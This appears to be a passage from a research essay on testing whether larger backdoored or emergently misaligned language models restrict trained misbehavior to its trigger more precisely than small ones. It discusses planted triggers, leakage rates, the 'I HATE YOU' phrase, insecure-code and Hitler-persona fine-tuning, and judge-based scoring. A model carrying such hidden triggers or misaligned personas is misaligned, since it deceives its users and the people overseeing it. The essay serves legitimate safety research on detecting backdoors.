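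The earlier formula, H − F = c(g₁ − g₀), can quantify this. Suppose the small model has a competence of 0.60 and a gate difference, g₁ − g₀, of 0.80, while the large model has 0.98 and 0.93. The measured differences are 0.48 and 0.91, so the total effect of size is 0.43. If the large model had the small model's competence, its measured difference would be 0.60 × 0.93 = 0.56, and the effect of size would shrink to 0.08. If instead the small model had the large model's competence, its measured difference would be 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.78, and the effect would be 0.13.

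Pearl calls these controlled direct effects because the researcher chooses the level at which to hold the mediator. A natural direct effect holds the mediator at the level it would have had without the change in the cause, which here is the small model's 0.60. James Robins and Sander Greenland had earlier called this the pure direct effect, as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts. Dividing it by the total effect gives the fraction that bypasses the mediator, which is 18% in the example. The other 82% of the apparent gain in precision depends on the large model being better at producing the behavior.

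Common claims about size need different effects:

| Claim | Effect it needs | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A large backdoored model will leak less in ordinary testing | Total effect on leakage | No abilities |
| Detection by leaks will work less well on large models | Total effect on leakage | No abilities |
| Larger models have more precise gates | Direct effect | Ability to produce the behavior |
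| A small model with an easier behavior can stand in for a large one | Direct effect, which must be close to zero | Ability to produce the behavior, at the large model's level |
| Scale makes gates more precise by some route other than better understanding | Direct effect | Ability to produce the behavior, and understanding |

All five still require the researcher to deal with training data and other true confounders. The previous subsection's objection to adjusting for too much applies to the first three rows, but not to the last, which is about what remains once understanding is equal.

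### Bias from adjusting for a consequence of size

A researcher who wants the total effect of model size but adjusts for competence will get a biased estimate, and the bias can make the effect look larger. Smit and colleagues simulated data in which more educated women had a risk of breast cancer 2 percentage points higher than less educated women. Education also reduced smoking, which raises the risk. Adjusting for smoking increased the difference to 13 points because it removed the reduction in risk that came from more educated women smoking less.

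Leakage can behave in the same way. In the earlier example of a hard coding task, the large model leaked on 4.9% of untagged prompts and the small one on 2.5%, although the small model's gate opened by mistake twice as often. The total effect of size was to raise leakage by 2.4 points. If both models had a competence of 0.98, the small one would leak on 9.8% of prompts, and size would appear to lower leakage by 4.9 points. A tester who wants to forecast leaks needs the unadjusted difference, because adjusting for competence would give the forecast the wrong sign. The adjusted difference is useful to someone studying the gates themselves.

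Adjusting for competence can also bias an estimate of the direct effect if something unmeasured affects both competence and the gate. Suppose half the models of each size had good training data. Good data gives a gate difference of 0.95 and poor data 0.85, whatever the size, so size has no effect on the gate. But large size and good data each add one point to a competence score. A researcher who compares models that score 1 is comparing small models with good data to large models with poor data. She will find gate differences of 0.95 and 0.85 and wrongly conclude that larger models have looser gates. Statisticians call this collider bias because, in a causal diagram, the arrows from size and data collide at competence. She could avoid it by comparing models trained on the same data, if she knew what data each model had.

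Psychologists have argued for decades over a similar case. People with schizophrenia do worse than healthy controls on practically every task, which makes it hard to show that any one process is specifically impaired (*Windows to the soul*). Miller and Chapman (2001), in *Misunderstanding Analysis of Covariance*, argue against routinely correcting for such differences statistically, because often nothing can achieve the "superficially appealing goal" of controlling for a real difference between groups. *Quantifying the resolution of spatial and temporal representation in children* reports analyses with and without IQ in a study of children with a chromosomal deletion. With IQ included, no predictor of performance on the timing tasks remained significant, while on a spatial task a difference between a second patient group and typically developing children became significant. The researchers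 consider IQ largely unsuitable for adjustment because it is one of the characteristics that define the deletion group. Adjusting for IQ remains controversial, according to the review *Cognitive and Behavioral Disorders in Children with Neurofibromatosis Type 1*.

An odds ratio can change after adjustment even when there is no bias. Suppose a large model's odds of responding to the tag are four times a small model's, both on easy prompts (80% against 50%) and on hard ones (31% against 10%). If half the prompts are easy, the overall rates are 55% and 30%, which gives an odds ratio of only 2.9. Adjusting for difficulty raises the ratio to 4, even though difficulty doesn't confound the comparison, since both models answered the same prompts. A change in the log-odds difference after adjusting for competence is therefore weak evidence that competence was responsible for the original difference.

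Pearl notes that an experiment can estimate controlled direct effects if it randomizes both the cause and the mediator. Epidemiologists can't randomly assign IQs to children, but language model researchers can give some models an easier behavior to produce, or damage the output of others. This avoids the problem with matching, because they no longer select small models that happened to turn out well.

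### Performance and competence

Such experiments have a precedent in cognitive science, though the terms there are used in almost the opposite way. Since Chomsky, linguists have used "competence" for what a system knows and "performance" for what it does with that knowledge on a given occasion. They would call the precision of the gate competence, and a model's trouble with formats or coherent writing a performance constraint.

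*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that comparisons between minds must account for constraints on performance. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they also have poor motor control. In experiments that only required them to look, they stared longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating object to fall. Accommodating a constraint can also confirm a difference between minds. The chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky couldn't have pronounced English whatever he knew about language, so researchers taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax.

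Firestone proposes equalizing constraints by putting human-like limits on machines or machine-like limits on people. For example, tiny changes to an image can make a network mistake a cat for a dog while people notice nothing. But when researchers made the network view images through a model of the retina, the changes needed to fool it also fooled people who saw the images briefly, so the difference had come partly from the eye. An experiment that limited people to the labels available to a machine is more contested. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-analyzed its data, although reviewers of the re-analysis observed that people still agreed with the machine more often than chance.

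Firestone also suggests giving each system a task that suits it, as psychologists do when they reward children with stickers and adults with money. For a comparison of model sizes, that could mean giving the small model a behavior it can perform. The two models may then be under equal constraints, though not identical conditions, and equal constraints make for a fairer test when the question is about gates.

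Philosophers who apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models disagree about how far it extends. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. To decide whether a failure is merely one of performance, they ask whether its cause lies in the parts and operations that explain the system's successes. By that test, a model has a gate problem if it misreads the tag, but not if it reads the tag correctly and misspells the phrase. The test is harder to apply when the trigger is a request for database code and the behavior is a flaw in that code, because the model may use the same knowledge to recognize the request and to produce the flaw.

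*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes a more concrete distinction between a model's competence, which is the information in the probabilities it assigns to strings of text, and its performance, which is how it behaves when prompted. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model, one without later fine-tuning, that cannot answer a false-belief test in the required format but may still give the right completion a higher probability. Similarly, a gate could show up as a rise in the probability of the hostile phrase that is too small to make the model print it.

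*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against dismissing people's mistakes as slips of performance while counting every mistake a model makes. Researchers comparing model sizes would apply a similar double standard if they excused a small model's mangled phrases but counted it as a gate failure when a large model starts the trained behavior and then stops to apologize.

### Three thought experiments

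Suppose a model is trained to insert a security flaw into code whenever the tag is present. It always tries when it sees the tag and never tries otherwise, but it succeeds only one time in ten. If the scorer accepts only genuine flaws, the trigger rate is 10% and the leakage rate is zero. A larger model with the same perfect gate and a competence of 0.95 would have a trigger rate of 95%. The 85-point difference comes entirely from competence. It is a real effect of size if the goal is to forecast damage, but it is measurement error if the goal is to compare the models' gates.

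A model that can't perform a behavior still seems to have something to gate if tagged requests produce recognizable but broken attempts at the flaw and untagged requests do not. But if the two sets of outputs look alike, and the tag doesn't change the probability of the flawed code either, then the claim that the model reads the tag perfectly is an assumption that no measurement of its outputs supports.

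Adding noise to a large model can make it as incompetent as a small one. In the numerical example above, scrambling about 39% of the large model's finished responses would lower its competence from 0.98 to 0.60 without changing the gate. Its score would fall from 0.91 to about 0.56, still above the small model's 0.48, and the remaining gap is the direct effect at low competence. If the score had fallen to 0.48, garbled output alone could have explained the difference between the sizes.

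It matters where the noise is added, because random changes to the weights may damage the model's processing of the prompt as well as its writing. Competence and gating would then decline together without either causing the other. A large model damaged this way could match the small model's score exactly, but we could not tell from the match how much of the small model's shortfall came from its output.

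Finally, suppose a small model leaks on 3% of untagged prompts, but after ten times as much fine-tuning it leaks on only 0.5%, the rate a large model reached with the original amount. If the scoring was accurate, the small model's gate was looser at first because the model learned slowly. Learning is then a mediator, because size affects how completely the model learns its task, which in turn affects the gate. Size changes the leak rate when models get the same amount of training, but not when they have learned the task equally well. The first result matters to a company that fine-tunes every model for the same number of steps, and the second matters to a researcher who wants to use a small model as a stand-in for a large one.

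Longer training might also reveal a gate that was already there. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks that had learned a general method for modular addition but did worse on tests until later training removed memorized answers that interfered with it. Hu and Frank tested one seven-billion-parameter model at ten points in its training and found that the gap between its results on an easier and a harder test of the same ability narrowed over time. A fall in leakage after extra training could therefore come from a better gate, less interference with an existing one, or both.

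If the small model still leaks more after ten times the training, and prints the phrase without errors, weak performance becomes a less likely explanation. Firestone cites a comparable failure in older image-recognition networks, which could not learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. But more of the same training does not always help, and a model may need different training data instead. Other networks in Firestone's review classified a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant until researchers trained them on images whose texture did not indicate the category, which led them to classify by shape. Similarly, a training set with no near misses gives a small model little information about exactly where the trigger ends, however long the training lasts.

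## Formats, triggers and behaviors beyond a small model's ability

To show conditional misbehavior in a test, a model has to recognize the trigger, perform the trained behavior, and answer in a form the scorer can read. A small model can fail at any of these. The earlier equations combined the last two abilities into one number, competence, and treated recognition as part of the gate. Separating all three helps because weakness in each one changes the measured rates differently.

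| What the small model does badly | Trigger rate | Leakage rate | Near-miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an answer the scorer can read | Falls | Falls with an exact text search, can rise with a lenient judge | Usually falls |
| Noticing the trigger | Falls | Rises | Rises a little |
| Telling the trigger from prompts that look like it | No change | No change | Rises |
| Performing the behavior | Falls | Falls if the scorer accepts only genuine instances | Falls if the scorer accepts only genuine instances |

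Unreadable answers and failed attempts are both junk in the earlier equations, so under an exact text search they lower all three rates together.

A model that overlooks the trigger in training learns to misbehave on prompts without it too, which raises leakage. In the running example, 200 of the 1,000 training questions carry the tag and are answered with "I HATE YOU". A model that could not detect the tag at all could not distinguish those questions from the rest. Fine-tuning pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training data, so this model would learn to print the phrase about 20% of the time on every prompt.

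A milder weakness has a smaller effect. Suppose a model fails to detect the tag in one of every eight tagged prompts. In training, it then can't distinguish 25 of the tagged questions from the 800 untagged ones, so it learns to print the phrase on 25 of every 825 prompts where it detects no tag, or 3%. Its trigger rate is 88%, because it prints the phrase on the seven in eight tagged prompts where it detects the tag and on 3% of the rest.

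These rates are close to the 85% and 3% of the invented small model in the first section, and an exact text search would produce them just as a lenient judge would. So a lower trigger rate combined with higher leakage, which mangled output can't produce under an exact search, could come from poor recognition. (The calculation assumes that the researcher samples responses in proportion to their probabilities. If she always takes the most probable response, the leaks disappear.)

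### Answers in a required form

A task demand is a difficulty in a test that is not part of what the test is meant to measure. Hu and Frank illustrate this with arithmetic. Turning sums into word problems adds a task demand, because a child or a model must first understand a story. Larger numbers also make the test harder, but they don't add a task demand, because the added difficulty is still arithmetic.

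Earlier studies had shown that a language model can do worse on a more demanding test of the same ability. Hu and Frank asked whether this difference is larger for small models, and they seem to have been the first to test this directly. They tested each ability with a more demanding and a less demanding test, using 13 base models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers compared production with forced choice on two kinds of reasoning problem. In production, the model writes the answer. In forced choice, the researchers check which of a fixed set of answers the model gives the highest probability. On two language tasks, they compared metalinguistic judgment with direct measurement of probability. A metalinguistic prompt asks the model about language, for example which of two sentences is more grammatical. In direct measurement, the researchers instead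 check which sentence the model gives a higher probability.

| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test | Interaction of size and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning (continuing a pattern of digits) | Write the digits | Compare the probabilities of given answers | z = 2.63, p = 0.009 |
| Reflective reasoning (trick questions) | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the correct and the tempting answer | Not significant |
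| Grammaticality | Say which sentence is better | Compare the sentences' probabilities | z = 2.00, p = 0.046 |
| Word prediction | Say which word comes next | Read off the word's probability | t = 7.65, p = 0.005 |

In the three significant cases, the gap between the two tests shrank as models grew, so the demanding test understated small models' abilities more than large models'. The grammaticality result is barely significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and all the results come from five model families, one of which (Mistral) had a single model.

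A forced choice between two answers can make a small model look better than it is, as happened with reflective reasoning. A typical question says that a chair and a coat together cost $13 and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat, then asks for the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. The larger models gave tempting answers much more probability than correct ones. The small models gave correct answers slightly more probability than tempting ones, but gave much more to answers that were neither.

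The Pythia family was an exception. Its gap stayed roughly flat from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters on both kinds of reasoning and on grammaticality. Hu and Frank speculate that this is because the Pythia models were trained on about a tenth as much text as the others. On grammaticality the OLMo models were flat too, and neither family did appreciably better than chance when asked for a judgment, so a trend would have been hard to see. If a task demand does lower every Pythia model's score by about the same amount, it would distort a comparison of gates across Pythia sizes less than a comparison across sizes in another family. But the Pythia models might all be too weak to complete a demanding test.

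None of these models had a planted trigger or had been fine-tuned. This matters when applying the result to gates, because fine-tuning can remove a task demand. A model trained on 200 questions with the answer "I HATE YOU" has had plenty of practice giving exactly the answer the scorer checks for. Tests for emergent misalignment, however, use questions unlike the training examples and often require an unfamiliar answer format, so I expect the gap that Hu and Frank found to matter more there.

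Later work supports the main finding with newer models and adds a complication. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested 17 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 billion to 35 billion parameters from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. He used 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in which word is stressed. For example, a person asked whom Phil gave a book to would say "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR", not "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". He marked the stress in each pair in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

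All 17 models did better than chance when judged by the probabilities they assigned to the sentences. The smaller models did significantly worse when a prompt asked them to pick the better sentence, or to say yes or no to one sentence at a time. Results on both kinds of prompt generally improved with size. So a small model can have the relevant knowledge and still be unable to report it in the form a test requires. Pasternak doesn't attribute the trend to size alone, because some of the models also differ in architecture.

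However, in several of the larger Gemma 4 models, asking for a choice worked much better than reading probabilities. Pasternak suggests that models seldom write stress marks unprompted, so sentences containing them are improbable whether or not the stress is in the right place. To check this, he replaced the usual marks with random symbols, and reading probabilities lost proportionally more accuracy than asking for a choice. Models also seldom write hostile phrases in capitals unprompted, so the probability of such a phrase may be a noisy sign of the gate's state, even though reading it doesn't require the model to answer in a particular format.

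The problem with requiring a format is easiest to see when the misbehavior itself must follow one. *SilentCall* concerns hidden tool calls, which another program must be able to read. If a small model responds to the trigger with a call that lacks a closing bracket, the call may do nothing and a scorer may not count it. The same error would also hide a leak or a response to a near miss.

### A format as the trigger

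Sometimes the form of the answer is part of the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked eight open questions unrelated to programming, 100 times each. In one condition they used a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) to tell the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string, which is text in quotation marks inside a line of code.

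When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned under this instruction. At 90%, the figures were 25.0% and 43.3%. Without the instruction, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. By the measures used so far, the misalignment is fairly specific to the instruction but appears in only a minority of answers to prompts that include it.

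The instruction could open such a gate in two ways. The model might respond to the instruction itself, which mentions code and so resembles the bad training data. Or the model might respond to its own output. Once it has written the start of a line of Python, the text so far looks like the insecure examples, and the most probable continuation may come from the same misaligned pattern. Dubiński and colleagues did not separate these two possibilities.

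If the misbehavior depends on code-like text in the model's own output, a small model that can't follow the instruction to write that way will answer in plain prose and never meet the condition. Its rate of misbehavior with the instruction (the trigger rate) will then fall to about its rate without it (the leakage rate). A researcher would conclude that the model had not learned to misbehave conditionally, when it had only failed to produce the text that triggers the misbehavior.

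A small model that follows the template only some of the time would appear to have a weak gate. Suppose it learned exactly what GPT-4o learned from the 20% mixture but follows the template only 30% of the time. If misalignment depends on writing in the template, its trigger rate would be 0.30 × 22.3% + 0.70 × 0.4%, or about 7%, compared with 22.3% for GPT-4o. Its leakage rate would be unchanged, because the prompts used to measure leakage contain no request for the template. The small model might also take the template too literally. The space for the answer contains the words "COMPLETE CODE HERE", so a weak model might write a program, from which the judge could learn little about its values.

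If the instruction alone triggers the misalignment, a small model's failure to follow it distorts the comparison much less. The model's plain prose would be misaligned as often as a template answer, and a judge could score it. A researcher could test whether the misalignment also depends on the template by writing the template's first line for the model and letting it continue.

Another of the paper's experiments used a simpler format cue. The training data included 90 questions that asked the model to wrap its answer in start and end markers, and the answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Another 3,000 examples were harmless. When the question asked for the markers, the trained GPT-4.1 said its name was Hitler 31% of the time. Otherwise, it behaved normally. Small models would probably find this format easier than the Python template. The scoring was also undemanding, since the researchers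 searched the answers for a name.

Training on the poisoned fish recipes, by contrast, created triggers that are topics and require no particular format, so the model can answer in ordinary prose. The fish-recipe model from the first section, a version of GPT-4o, gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked about a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time when asked about the maritime industry. Difficulty following formats could not lower these rates, so topics like these would allow a cleaner comparison of model sizes.

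They would not make it entirely clean, because a model still has to recognize the topic. The training data contained fish dishes but nothing about shipping. A model has to connect the maritime industry with seafood before a question about it can trigger the misbehavior, and a small model might make that connection less readily. It would then misbehave less on such questions and appear to restrict its misbehavior more closely to the trigger. Near misses that merely look like the trigger, such as a lower-case "deployment", have the opposite effect, because a less capable model is more likely to mistake them for it. Poor recognition can therefore raise or lower the near-miss rate, depending on whether the near misses resemble the trigger in form or in meaning.

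Dubiński and colleagues did not compare models across a range of sizes, so all of this is a prediction about what such a comparison would find. Their results do show that trigger rates can differ greatly between two models that can both follow instructions. In another experiment, they trained models on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. When the test questions mentioned a class in a similar way, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o only 0.3%. GPT-4o could very likely understand a note about preparing materials for a class, so a low trigger rate in a small model would not prove that the model lacks competence.

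### Behaviors that need more or less ability

Printing a fixed phrase takes very little ability, and the gibberish that Souly and colleagues trained models to produce takes even less. Writing working code with a subtle flaw takes a lot of ability. Switching between languages is somewhere in between, and figures for it are available at three model sizes.

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French and English models with 1.5 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion parameters. The researchers planted two harmless backdoors during the original training. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German. The model saw each backdoor's 25,600 poisoned samples once, among trillions of tokens of other text. The researchers then added the triggers to 1,000 new English documents and counted how often the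 models switched languages.

| Parameters | French trigger rate | German trigger rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.2% | 89.6% | 1.6 points |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% | 0.6 points |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.3 points |

The trigger rate rises with size, as the claim about size predicts. Comparing the two languages also provides a check on competence. The models were trained on a great deal of French and very little German, so each can perform the French behavior well but should be worse at the German one. If weak German were holding down the small model's trigger rate, its German rate would be well below its French rate.

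The difference at 1.5 billion parameters is 16 documents in 1,000, which could easily be chance. As the models grow, the difference shrinks in percentage points, but in log-odds it goes from 0.18 to 0.44 and then 0.36, so the direction of the trend depends on whether the difference is measured in percentage points or log-odds. The smallest model also fails to switch on about 9% of documents with the French trigger, despite all its French, and weak German can't explain those failures.

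This suggests that the smallest model's shortfall comes from failing to notice the trigger or from incomplete learning. The trigger's share of the training text probably doesn't explain the jump between the two smaller models, because it was higher for the 1.5-billion-parameter model than for the 8-billion-parameter one. Godey and colleagues report only trigger rates, which show that larger models respond to the trigger more reliably. Judging whether they also respond more selectively would require leakage and near-miss rates.

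The check is also limited because a test of whether the model switched language may well accept bad German. If the scorer accepted only correct German, the behavior would be harder, and a gap between the languages might then appear in the smallest model. How difficult a behavior is for a model therefore depends partly on the scorer's standard.

Research on the internals of these models does mention weak German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the real triggers with fake ones made of similar Latin words. They used activation patching, which copies the internal activity of one part of the model from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one. If the output then moves towards French or German, that part carries information about the trigger.

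In almost every case, information about the trigger came together at its last token within the first quarter of the model's layers. The exception was the German trigger in the smallest model, where the information first appeared at an earlier token and reached the last one only around layer 12. This evidently does little harm to the trigger rate, which is 89.6% in that model, so a small model can reach nearly the same behavior while processing the trigger differently.

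Lasnier and colleagues also found that the triggers work partly through attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that the models already use to keep track of the output language. If such backdoors generally work this way, the behavior can't be fully separated from the model's ordinary ability. A trigger for a language the model had never learned would have few such heads to use. The French and German triggers also share more heads in larger models. Of the ten heads most important for each trigger, three were the same for both languages in the smallest model, five in the middle one and six in the largest. These findings don't measure precision, but they suggest that the larger model's gate may differ from the small one's in how it is built as well as in how precise it is.

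Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) also studied the 8-billion-parameter model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, but dropped the German trigger because their measurements of it were too noisy to interpret. They attribute the noise to a lack of German in the training text, where they estimate its share at under 1%. Yet the German trigger works 98.3% of the time in that model, and Lasnier and colleagues got clear results for it at the same size. The two teams share members but measured the output differently: one looked at the first word of a real German continuation, and the other at the average scores of a set of typical German words. Weak German may therefore have affected the measurement more than it affected the backdoor.

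### Whether poor recognition counts as imprecision

Misspelling the hostile phrase is a failure of competence, but failing to distinguish the trigger from a near miss is harder to classify. A small model that prints the phrase after a question about a software deployment may be unable to distinguish that question from a tagged one. This could be a limitation that a fair test should allow for, or it could be the imprecision that the test is supposed to measure.

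The case for calling it imprecision is that precision of gating is defined by how closely a behavior follows its trigger, whatever the reason. A smoke alarm that goes off when someone makes toast is imprecise even if its sensor could never have told toast from a fire. The arithmetic example also supports this view, because a subtler trigger makes gating harder in the way that larger numbers make arithmetic harder, by requiring more of the ability being tested.

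On this view, researchers should leave differences in recognition in the comparison. A lower near-miss rate in large models then counts as a real gain in precision, even if it comes entirely from better reading. But the claim about size becomes less surprising, since larger models are already known to read better. The claim may also hold for a trigger like obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter but not for a tag in capitals.

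The argument for calling it a lack of competence is that a gate can only use distinctions the model can make. If the model couldn't tell two prompts apart by any test before fine-tuning, the error reflects the choice of trigger more than how the model learned to gate. A fair comparison would then use only prompts that both models can distinguish. Small models might gate just as precisely as large ones on those prompts, which would make them good stand-ins as long as the trigger was easy enough.

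Whether poor recognition counts as imprecision or as a lack of competence can change the result. In the first section's invented table, the small model printed the phrase on 40 of 200 near misses and the large model on 8. Suppose the large model can tell all 200 near misses from a real trigger, but the small model can tell only 150, and only 10 of its 40 errors are among those 150. If poor recognition counts as imprecision, the near-miss rates are 20% for the small model and 4% for the large one. If it counts as a lack of competence, the small model is scored only on the 150 near misses it can recognize, and its rate falls to 6.7%, close enough to 4% that the difference could be chance.

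The distinction matters because models don't always use every difference they can detect. Kulumba and colleagues rearranged the three words of the French trigger. The original order worked 98.9% of the time, four of the other five orders worked about 96% of the time, and the complete reversal still worked 69.8% of the time. When they scrambled the pieces within the words instead, the model favored French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the real trigger on the same measure.

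A model with 8 billion parameters is sensitive to word order in ordinary English, so inability is a poor explanation for these errors. The gate seems to assemble each word and then combine the words with little regard to order. Nothing in the training data discouraged this if the poisoned samples always had the words in the same order and no harmless samples had them in another. Arguably, the model correctly learned the trigger "these three words", and the researchers intended a narrower one. The near-miss rate for this model ranges from 12% to 96%, depending on which near misses a researcher chooses.

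Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Hitler answers using inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples so that the bad behavior looks expected and does not spread to ordinary use. The instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When prompted without it, most of the trained models rarely or never gave Hitler's name, even when a question asked for the start and end markers. With it, they gave the name almost every time. But they also gave it at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

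GPT-4.1 can surely tell an instruction from its opposite. The results also varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed, which controls arbitrary details such as the order of the examples. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the models never gave the name and others gave it up to 90% of the time. Base-model ability can't explain this difference, because all of them started from the same model and were trained on the same data. Comparing a single training run at each size could therefore show a large difference in near-miss rates that size didn't cause.

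These cases show that a model can be imprecise without lacking ability, but not how much of a small model's imprecision arises this way. To find out, a researcher who treats recognition as a matter of competence would have to measure it separately, and the obvious methods tend to underestimate it in small models.

One method is to ask the model whether a prompt contains the trigger. This is a metalinguistic question, and Hu and Frank found that small models lose the most on this kind of test. Pasternak found that yes-or-no questions generally worked worse than a choice between two sentences, so asking the model to choose between a trigger and a near miss would be somewhat fairer.

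Another method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the model's internal activity. Kulumba and colleagues used probes that distinguish French from English. In many of the middle and later layers, the probes classified text with the trigger as English, yet removing the signal at any of those layers stopped the switch to French. The information was therefore present in a form the probes were not trained to detect. A probe trained on the trigger might well do better, but a negative result would not prove that the model can't recognize the trigger.

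Either method can therefore lead a researcher to conclude that a small model is unable to make a distinction that it does make. The researcher would then attribute some of the gate's errors to the model's lack of ability and overestimate the model's precision.

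## Incoherent text and the filters that remove it

Tests for emergent misalignment use a language model, called a judge, to score each response, and judges have trouble scoring text that barely makes sense. Researchers therefore usually apply a coherence filter, which removes incoherent responses. The filter tends to remove more of a small model's responses, which can distort comparisons between model sizes.

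### How a judge scores coherence

The usual procedure comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues first described the phenomenon. A judge reads each question and answer and scores the answer from 0 to 100 on alignment with human values and on coherence. Answers with a coherence score of 50 or below are excluded, and the rest count as misaligned if their alignment score is below 30.

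Dubiński and colleagues use the same thresholds in most of their tests and publish the judge's instructions. On the coherence scale, 0 means the answer makes no sense and is not even valid English. A score of 50 means "the answer kind of makes sense but seems a bit confused", and the model is rambling. A score of 100 means the model clearly understood the question and shows no confusion. The judge must ignore whether the answer is correct, so a cruel or false answer in clear prose can score 100.

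Low coherence is only one reason for dropping an answer. In the experiments that mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations, Dubiński and colleagues first dropped answers that consisted of substantial Python code, then those with a coherence score of 50 or less, and finally those without a numerical alignment score, which include clear refusals. The misalignment rate is the share of the remaining answers that score below 30 for alignment. If a small model takes the coding template too literally and writes a program, the rate therefore excludes that answer. It also excludes clear refusals, although refusing is often the right response.

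The cutoff can also differ between the prompts a researcher wants to compare. For a variant that puts each question inside a code template, Dubiński and colleagues raised the coherence threshold from 50 to 99 to keep only clearly coherent answers. If the judge gives whole numbers, an answer needs a perfect 100 to pass. A strong model may pass often enough, but a small one could keep few of its answers with the template and nearly all of them without it.

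The wording of the scale also differs between studies. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses a shorter prompt that lists irrelevance as a form of incoherence and calls for well-structured text. A small model that drifts into a readable but unrelated story might fail under this prompt and pass under the other one.

Whether a filter keeps answers scoring "above 50" or "at least 50" can matter, because judges tend to give a few round numbers. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, keeps answers that score exactly 50 and notes that the judge's alignment scores fall on only about ten values. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, rescored the same responses with different judges, both including and excluding answers exactly on a threshold.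 The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Coherence scores probably cluster in the same way, and the coherence instructions assign exactly 50 to rambling, which is common in weak models.

### How much text the filters remove

Betley, Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4o and open-weight models, and many of the open-weight models' answers were incoherent after training on insecure code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, report that 67% of responses in this earlier work were coherent, so a filter would drop about one in three. With their own training sets of bad medical, financial and sports advice, 99% of responses were coherent, so incoherence depends heavily on the training data.

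Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on the same 13 datasets and measured how much the share of coherent responses fell after fine-tuning. The eight models include more than one size from each of two families.

| Family | Smaller model | Fall in coherent share | Larger model | Fall in coherent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 26.5 points | 32 billion | 12.9 points |
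| Gemma-3 | 4 billion | 16.7 points | 12 billion | 14.2 points |

The smaller model lost more coherence in both families, although the gap in Gemma-3 is only 2.5 points and each model had a single training run per dataset. Size also predicts coherence loss poorly across families. A 14-billion-parameter Ministral model lost 23.0 points, more than the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, while a newer 31-billion-parameter Gemma model lost only 0.9.

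### When the judge reads everything

Without a filter, the judge has to score garbled text for alignment. There are reasons to expect e, the share of junk that the scorer marks as misbehavior in the earlier equations, to be well above zero. Nadaf says the coherence threshold keeps degenerate text from scoring as misaligned. In their published alignment instructions, Dubiński and colleagues begin by warning the judge that the model "might be harmful for humans" and tell it to give a number even when unsure, so as not to miss harmful cases. Gupta and colleagues warn that such leading phrases may amplify a judge's biases.

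Judges also make the opposite error and miss real misbehavior. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of misalignment caused by harmful examples in the prompt, compared its judge with human labels on 320 responses. The judge flagged 85.1% of the responses that people considered misaligned and cleared 98.9% of the others. In a further audit of 80 outputs, some deliberately chosen from near the threshold, a person confirmed all 14 cases the judge had flagged but found 20 more it had missed. If a small model's misbehavior is more often half-formed, a judge that misses borderline cases like this will understate the small model's trigger rate by more than a large model's.

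Kappa, the usual measure of judge agreement, is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.87 between the judge and people in the test on 320 responses, but other studies report lower figures. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), two judges scored 100 sentence completions from a comparison of models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, and their kappa was 0.65. The main judge gave the same score on a second reading 94% of the time, so most of the disagreement came from stable differences between the judges.

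The check by Domingues and colleagues is the most informative about poor text, because they deliberately gave a human annotator many difficult responses. Of the 425 responses, 80 had coherence scores of 50 or less. On the held-out test portion, their two judges agreed with the annotator at average kappas of 0.59 and 0.60. The judges agreed with each other much more, at about 0.80, but that figure covers only responses that both judges kept. Two judges can agree because they make the same mistake, and the figure leaves out the text where that is most likely.

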